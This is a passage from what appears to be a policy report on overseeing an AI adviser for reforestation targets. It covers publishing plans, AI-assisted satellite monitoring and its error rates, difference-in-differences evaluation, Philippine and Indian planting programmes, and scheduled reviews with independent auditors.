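The duty to publish would easily extend to an AI adviser. The department could publish the recommended plan, the rejected alternatives and the commission, then allow a fixed period for comment before the minister decides. Because an AI adviser can produce a new plan in hours, the law would need to set a minimum period. Otherwise, people could end up commenting on a plan that the department had already replaced.

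The duty to respond requires ministers to explain why they reject the CCC's recommended level, which makes accepting it easier. That may be reasonable for a committee of independent experts, but with an AI adviser it would encourage officials to approve whatever the software returned. Ministers should therefore also have to give reasons for accepting a recommendation and respond to the main objections.

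An AI adviser has no direct equivalent of the CCC's independence. The CCC's members can recommend something that ministers dislike, but a department that writes an AI adviser's objective can keep adjusting it until the answer is convenient. Publishing every version of the objective, with the plan each one produced, would let the public see these adjustments.

On 9 September 2026 MPs called the CCC's chief executive, Emma Pinchbeck, and a senior colleague to answer questions on the UK's progress (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). MPs cannot hold an AI adviser to account in this way, so the official who signed the commission and the developer who built the adviser should appear instead. They could bring the software with them, so that an MP who doubted the 70 per cent survival rate could ask for 60 per cent and see how the plan changed.

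## Checking results and correcting the policy

An MP can try different survival rates in the software, but once the trees are planted, somebody can count how many survive. Many governments instead report how many trees they planted, which is easier to measure.

The National Greening Program in the Philippines shows the difference between area planted and forest gained. No AI adviser chose its sites, but a department that follows one will have to measure both. The programme began in 2011 with a target of 1.5 billion trees on 1.5 million hectares, and the environment department reports planting almost 2 million hectares by 2018. Yet *National Greening Program* (2019), a report by the country's public auditor, the Commission on Audit, found that forest cover grew by only 177,441 hectares between 2010 and 2015, about 12 per cent of the target.

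*National Greenwashing Program* (2025), an investigation published by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, reports that official data on the Philippine greening program are based heavily on the number of seedlings shipped out, on the assumption that most survive. Auditors who sampled seedlings in 2012 found that 61 per cent had survived, below the standard of 85 per cent (PIDS, *PHL greening program falls below government's target*).

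A count of trees planted can only go up. A department that replants the same hillside three times because the saplings keep dying can report three times as many trees. Better measures exist, listed here roughly in order of cost:

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Count living trees on a random sample of plots | Growth, and deaths after the count |
| Canopy cover | Measure tree crowns in satellite images | Saplings, and the difference between a plantation and a natural forest |
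| Carbon | Measure trunks and soil on sample plots, then scale up | Wildlife and livelihoods |
| Species | Send people who can identify plants, birds and insects | Livelihoods |
| Household income | Survey families with and without the scheme | The state of the forest |

Survival counts are affordable because a sample is enough. In the invented region, visiting 400 randomly chosen one-hectare plots in the valley would give the survival rate to within about 5 percentage points. For a national scheme, satellites may be even cheaper.

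### How AI-assisted monitoring works

Measurement, reporting and verification starts with the department mapping the boundary of each site and recording its planting date. Software collects satellite images of the site, and an AI model uses them to estimate the number of trees, their height or the area they cover. The model is trained on trees that people marked by hand or that aircraft scanned with lasers. Field crews measure some plots to correct the estimates, and an independent verifier checks the sites and the calculations. The UN's food and agriculture agency considers the fieldwork essential for national reporting and climate finance (FAO's *Artificial intelligence in forest monitoring*).

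Maps of reforestation sites are often wrong. *A Global Dataset of Location Data Integrity-Assessed Reforestation Efforts* (John, Allotey and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.29 million planting sites from 45,628 projects. About 15 per cent of the projects had no location data that a computer could read. Of the sites with such data, about 79 per cent failed at least one of ten checks. Some boundaries were almost perfect circles, which suggests that somebody drew them around a single point. Others matched a whole administrative district.

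Small errors in site boundaries matter too. The official site boundaries obtained by Lighthouse Reports (2025), one of the organisations behind the Philippine investigation, were about 100 metres too far north-west. The average site in that programme covers 15 hectares. If a site of that size were square, a third of the land inside the shifted boundary would belong to the neighbours.

Young trees are the hardest to detect by satellite. A thousand saplings per hectare, each with a crown one metre across, cover only 8 per cent of the ground. One widely used satellite product records tree cover only where crowns fill more than 15 per cent of a 300-metre square, so it would show this healthy plantation as treeless.

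Newer models use sharper images. The World Resources Institute (WRI) has adapted DINOv3, an image model it helped Meta develop, to count individual trees as early as eight months after planting. WRI says preliminary results are 80 per cent as accurate as field methods, at 3 per cent of the cost. It doesn't explain how it calculated the 80 per cent, so a department would need to run its own test.

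*Counting Trees from Satellite Imagery with Noisy Supervision* (Gominski, Mugabowindekwe and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of counting trees on three continents. The paper's own method was the most accurate, but its average error on a small patch of land was 37 per cent of the average count in China and France, and 51 per cent in Rwanda. Errors on single patches partly cancel out across a region, unless the model tends to overcount or undercount.

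A model can be far less accurate in a place it was not trained on. The version trained only on Rwanda had an average error of 1,066 per cent in China, more than ten times the average count. Both the forests and the satellites were different, so the test does not show which caused the failure. A version trained on all three countries had errors of 42 to 52 per cent. A department should therefore ask for the model's error in its own region, with the satellite it will use.

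Large trees are much easier to monitor. *Large trees of the Sierra Nevada, California* (2026) maps 6.5 million trees with crowns of at least 100 square metres and tracks the health of each one. Ground checks found that fewer than 5 per cent of the trees it classed as alive were dead. Satellite monitoring will therefore become more reliable as a wood ages, but the department needs to know about failures while the trees are small.

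A plantation can also look like natural forest in satellite images. Choksi, Powers and colleagues report in *Synergies and trade-offs between tree cover expansion efforts within and outside forests* that tree cover in the Chinese province of Sichuan grew by 32 per cent between 2000 and 2015, while native forest shrank by about 7 per cent. People had cleared some of the lost forest to plant a single species. A department that pays for canopy cover needs a separate map of natural forest from before the scheme began.

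### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect measurement of tree cover does not show what the policy achieved. Suppose that canopy cover on planted plots rises from 20 to 30 per cent in ten years. Over the same period it rises from 20 to 26 per cent on unplanted plots with similar soil, slope and grazing, perhaps because farmers across the district keep fewer goats. The policy's effect is the difference between the two gains:

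(30 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 4 percentage points

A department that reported the full 10 points would be claiming credit for 6 it did not cause. Where forest is shrinking, the raw change can instead understate the policy's effect. If planted plots stay at 20 per cent while matched plots fall to 15, the policy has added 5 points, although the planted plots show no change.

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. An analyst can check whether they changed by similar amounts in the years before planting. The policy must also not affect the comparison plots. If fences around the new trees pushed goats onto the unplanted plots and reduced their growth by 2 points, those plots would otherwise have gained 8 points, and the true effect is only 2.

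*Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods* (Coleman, Schultz and colleagues, 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to decades of planting in Kangra, a district of Himachal Pradesh in northern India. The study mapped 430 plantations in 60 randomly chosen local government areas and used satellite images from six dates between 1991 and 2018. Because the forest department had planted at different times, the study could compare land before and after planting while allowing for changes that affected the whole local area.

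On average, planting did not increase the share of land with dense canopy, even after 20 years. It also shifted the mix of trees away from the broadleaf species that local people prefer for firewood and fodder. Twenty-year-old plantations had about 10 per cent less broadleaf cover than new ones. In a survey of 2,400 households, 42 per cent used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9 per cent of those users rated their dependence on it as medium or high.

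Coleman and colleagues had expected Kangra to be one of the likelier places for planting to succeed, because it has capable local government and a long history of villagers helping to manage forests. This makes the result more worrying for the rest of India. However, the study counted any land with more than 40 per cent tree cover as dense canopy, so a wood that thickened from 50 to 70 per cent would not register as a gain. It also surveyed households only once, so it shows how people use the plantations but not how they would have lived without them.

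The Philippine programme did better in a similar test. *More than just carbon* (Pagel, Sileci and Palmer, 2024, updated January 2026) compares municipalities that joined early with those that joined later or never. It estimates that the programme increased tree cover by 4 per cent and cut the poverty rate by about 6 percentage points between 2011 and 2018. After the three years of payments ended, poverty kept falling in villages that had planted trees with a saleable crop, but the gains faded in those that had planted slow-growing native trees to protect the land.

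The estimated gain in tree cover is about 592,000 hectares, or 30 per cent of the area that the government reported planting. Pagel and colleagues regard this as a minimum because their satellite data miss young and scattered trees. The poverty result is less stable, since the effect falls to 2 points without the island of Mindanao.

The auditors' figure of 12 per cent measures something different, because they compared the country's forest before and after and had no comparison group. They thought just over half of the growth was natural and might be due to a ban on felling. National averages also hide local failures. Pansit and Parilla's *The National Greening Program had little effect on forest cover* reports that result for the Central Visayas region between 2013 and 2019. A government that sets regional targets should evaluate each region separately.

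### Tracing a failure to its source

When results are poor, the department has to find out why before it changes anything. Retraining the survival model will not help if the real problem is goats. Four causes are common, and each needs different records:

| Cause | Typical sign | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prediction | Trees die even where owners look after them | The original forecast, model version, soil and weather data, and species planted |
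| Bad objective | The scheme meets its target, but carbon, wildlife or incomes do not improve | The signed commission, the formula used and measurements of what it left out |
| Payment that drew the wrong land | Forest disappears shortly before enrolment, or owners plant where they would have planted anyway | Images from before the announcement, applications and data on owners who did not join |
| Poor upkeep | Trees survive on tended sites and die on neglected ones | Dated inspections, fencing and weeding records, and land rights |

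Suppose the model predicted 70 per cent survival in the valley, but only half the trees are alive after three years. If survival is 69 per cent on fenced sites and 31 per cent on an equal number of unfenced ones, the forecast was about right for fenced sites and the lack of fencing is the problem. If survival is 50 per cent on both, the forecast is more likely to be at fault. The analyst should compare sites with similar soil, because owners with the best land may also build the best fences.

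The Philippine programme had all four problems. Auditors found sites where less than 30 per cent of seedlings survived because the ground was too steep or otherwise unsuitable, and others planted with the wrong species. The fault here was a lack of predictions, since the department surveyed no sites in 2011 and had no budget for soil analysis until 2019.

The objective was also at fault. Field officials said that the targets were beyond their capacity, and the rush to meet them led to waste. Coleman and colleagues suspect a similar problem in India, where forest departments focus more on meeting planting targets than on the trees' later growth.

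PCIJ reports that some communities in the Philippines cut down forest to qualify for the payments. The investigators found a major deforestation event on one in every 25 hectares of the programme's land. That figure has no comparison group, so it does not show how much of the clearing the payments caused, and tree cover may still have increased overall. But the witnesses described the same incentive as in Mexico's Sembrando Vida.

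Upkeep failed when the three-year contracts ended. Villagers left to earn a living elsewhere, and sites without long-term land rights received little care. Longer contracts or secure land rights might have prevented this, but a better survival model would not have.

AI can also help with diagnosis. In *Using machine learning to uncover synergies between forest restoration and livelihood support*, Rana, Fischer and colleagues searched four decades of plantation data from northern India for the conditions in which forests and livelihoods improved together. Officials can use such patterns to decide where to look, but the patterns do not prove what caused a result.

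Checking results depends on accurate records from the start. John and colleagues found that projects use "planting date" to mean the date of registration, the start of carbon crediting or the day the trees were planted. A three-year survival rate isn't useful unless people know which date the three years are counted from.

### Nobody should mark their own work

In the Philippines, village organisations received their maintenance payments only if at least 85 per cent of the seedlings survived. Extension officers on six-month contracts with the environment department checked survival. Each officer covered hundreds of hectares of often dangerous country, and they admitted to auditors that they estimated areas instead of measuring them. Reported national survival for 2011 to 2015 was 82 to 83 per cent, far above the 61 per cent in the auditors' sample. The samples differ, so the gap does not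 prove that anyone cheated, but everybody involved had a reason to report high survival.

Some people knew the reports were false. Teofilo Tredez, who inspected sites in Palawan province, told PCIJ that he would receive a file describing a thriving plantation, then find only grassland at the site. He felt he couldn't report this because it would have called earlier reports into question. When auditors criticised the programme in 2013, the environment secretary, Ramon Paje, called it one of his department's two most successful programmes (Inquirer's *Tree planting, surveys DENR's top programs*).

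If the same AI model recommends a planting site and later judges whether trees are growing there, it can repeat its own mistake. For example, a model that confuses scrub with saplings may recommend scrubland and then report a high survival rate. The evaluation therefore needs different data and, ideally, different software.

Developers have a commercial or professional interest in good results. The World Resources Institute (WRI) proposes that buyers pay each year for every tree that AI confirms is alive, which would reward upkeep better than paying for planting. But WRI helped to build the technology and directs money to restoration projects, so somebody else should check the counts. The checker should choose the sites at random, visit without warning and earn the same fee whatever the result.

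### Correcting the policy before it is too late

Tree-planting mistakes become more expensive each year they go undetected. Suppose that 1,000 valley hectares are planted in 2028 with a species that cannot survive there. At £600 per hectare a year, the department will have spent £1.8 million if it discovers this after three years and £9 million after fifteen. Replanting also restarts the growth, and although a tax rate can change in the next budget, later spending cannot recover lost growing time. New trees planted in 2031 would have 19 years to grow before a 2050 deadline, while trees planted in 2043 would have only seven.

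Good evidence arrives slowly. In the western Himalaya, changes in canopy can take five to nine years to show up in satellite images. *Predicting the long-term social and ecological impacts of tree-planting programs* (2021) offers a partial solution, a tested set of measurements that officials can take during a project to predict its longer-term effects. The measurements come from community planting in northern India, so anyone using them in another region would have to test them again.

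The department should fix the review dates, and what happens at each, when it adopts the target. For the invented region, the schedule could be:

| Review | Evidence | Action if the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | Site boundary and images from before the announcement | Refuse payment for land cleared to qualify |
| Year 3 | Survival on 400 random valley plots | Pause new contracts below 63 per cent |
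| Year 8 | Canopy and incomes, compared with similar places outside the scheme | Change the payment or the upkeep rules |
| Year 15, then every ten years | Carbon and species | Change the species or the objective |

If survival is below 63 per cent, the department cannot meet the carbon target even by planting all the available land. If a sample shows 61 per cent survival, the true rate could be anywhere from 56 to 66 per cent, which justifies a pause and a larger survey. If the sample shows 57 per cent or lower, the whole range is below the threshold, and the department should abandon the target.

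A department that stops signing new contracts could keep paying owners who can show that they did the agreed work, and stop paying those who neglected the trees or lied about the land. The Philippine rule gave a village nothing for maintenance if too few trees survived, even after a storm. Such a rule protects public money, but it puts the weather risk on poor communities and encourages false reports.

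An independent auditor should be able to trigger the pause without the minister's permission, and should have a budget and a deadline. The Philippine contracts held back the last 10 per cent of payments until an outside evaluator had confirmed survival. By the end of 2019 no evaluator had finished, and villages were still waiting for money because the government had failed to arrange the check. If the auditor misses the deadline, the department should pay and bear the risk itself. It should also cover the cost of checking small farms, because a fixed fee would drive them out.

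After every update to the adviser, the department should repeat the tests the adviser passed before adoption. It should run the old and new versions on the same sites and publish which recommendations change. Updates to monitoring software need the same care. If the old version measures a wood's canopy cover at 20 per cent and the new one measures it at 26 per cent from the same image, switching versions between reviews adds a false increase of 6 percentage points. The analyst has to process the old and new images with the same version.

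Withdrawing a target is sometimes the right correction, but people who relied on it will lose money. Owners may have sold their cattle, and nurseries may have grown saplings that nobody now wants. The government invited these people to act, so whoever is legally at fault, it should honour existing contracts where the trees are healthy. Elsewhere, it should pay for clearing the site and for lost income until the land is productive again. If the valley pilot's 700 hectares took two years to return to pasture, the lost income alone would be £840,000. The department should set this money aside when it adopts the target, because a minister facing an unfunded bill has a reason to keep a failing scheme going.
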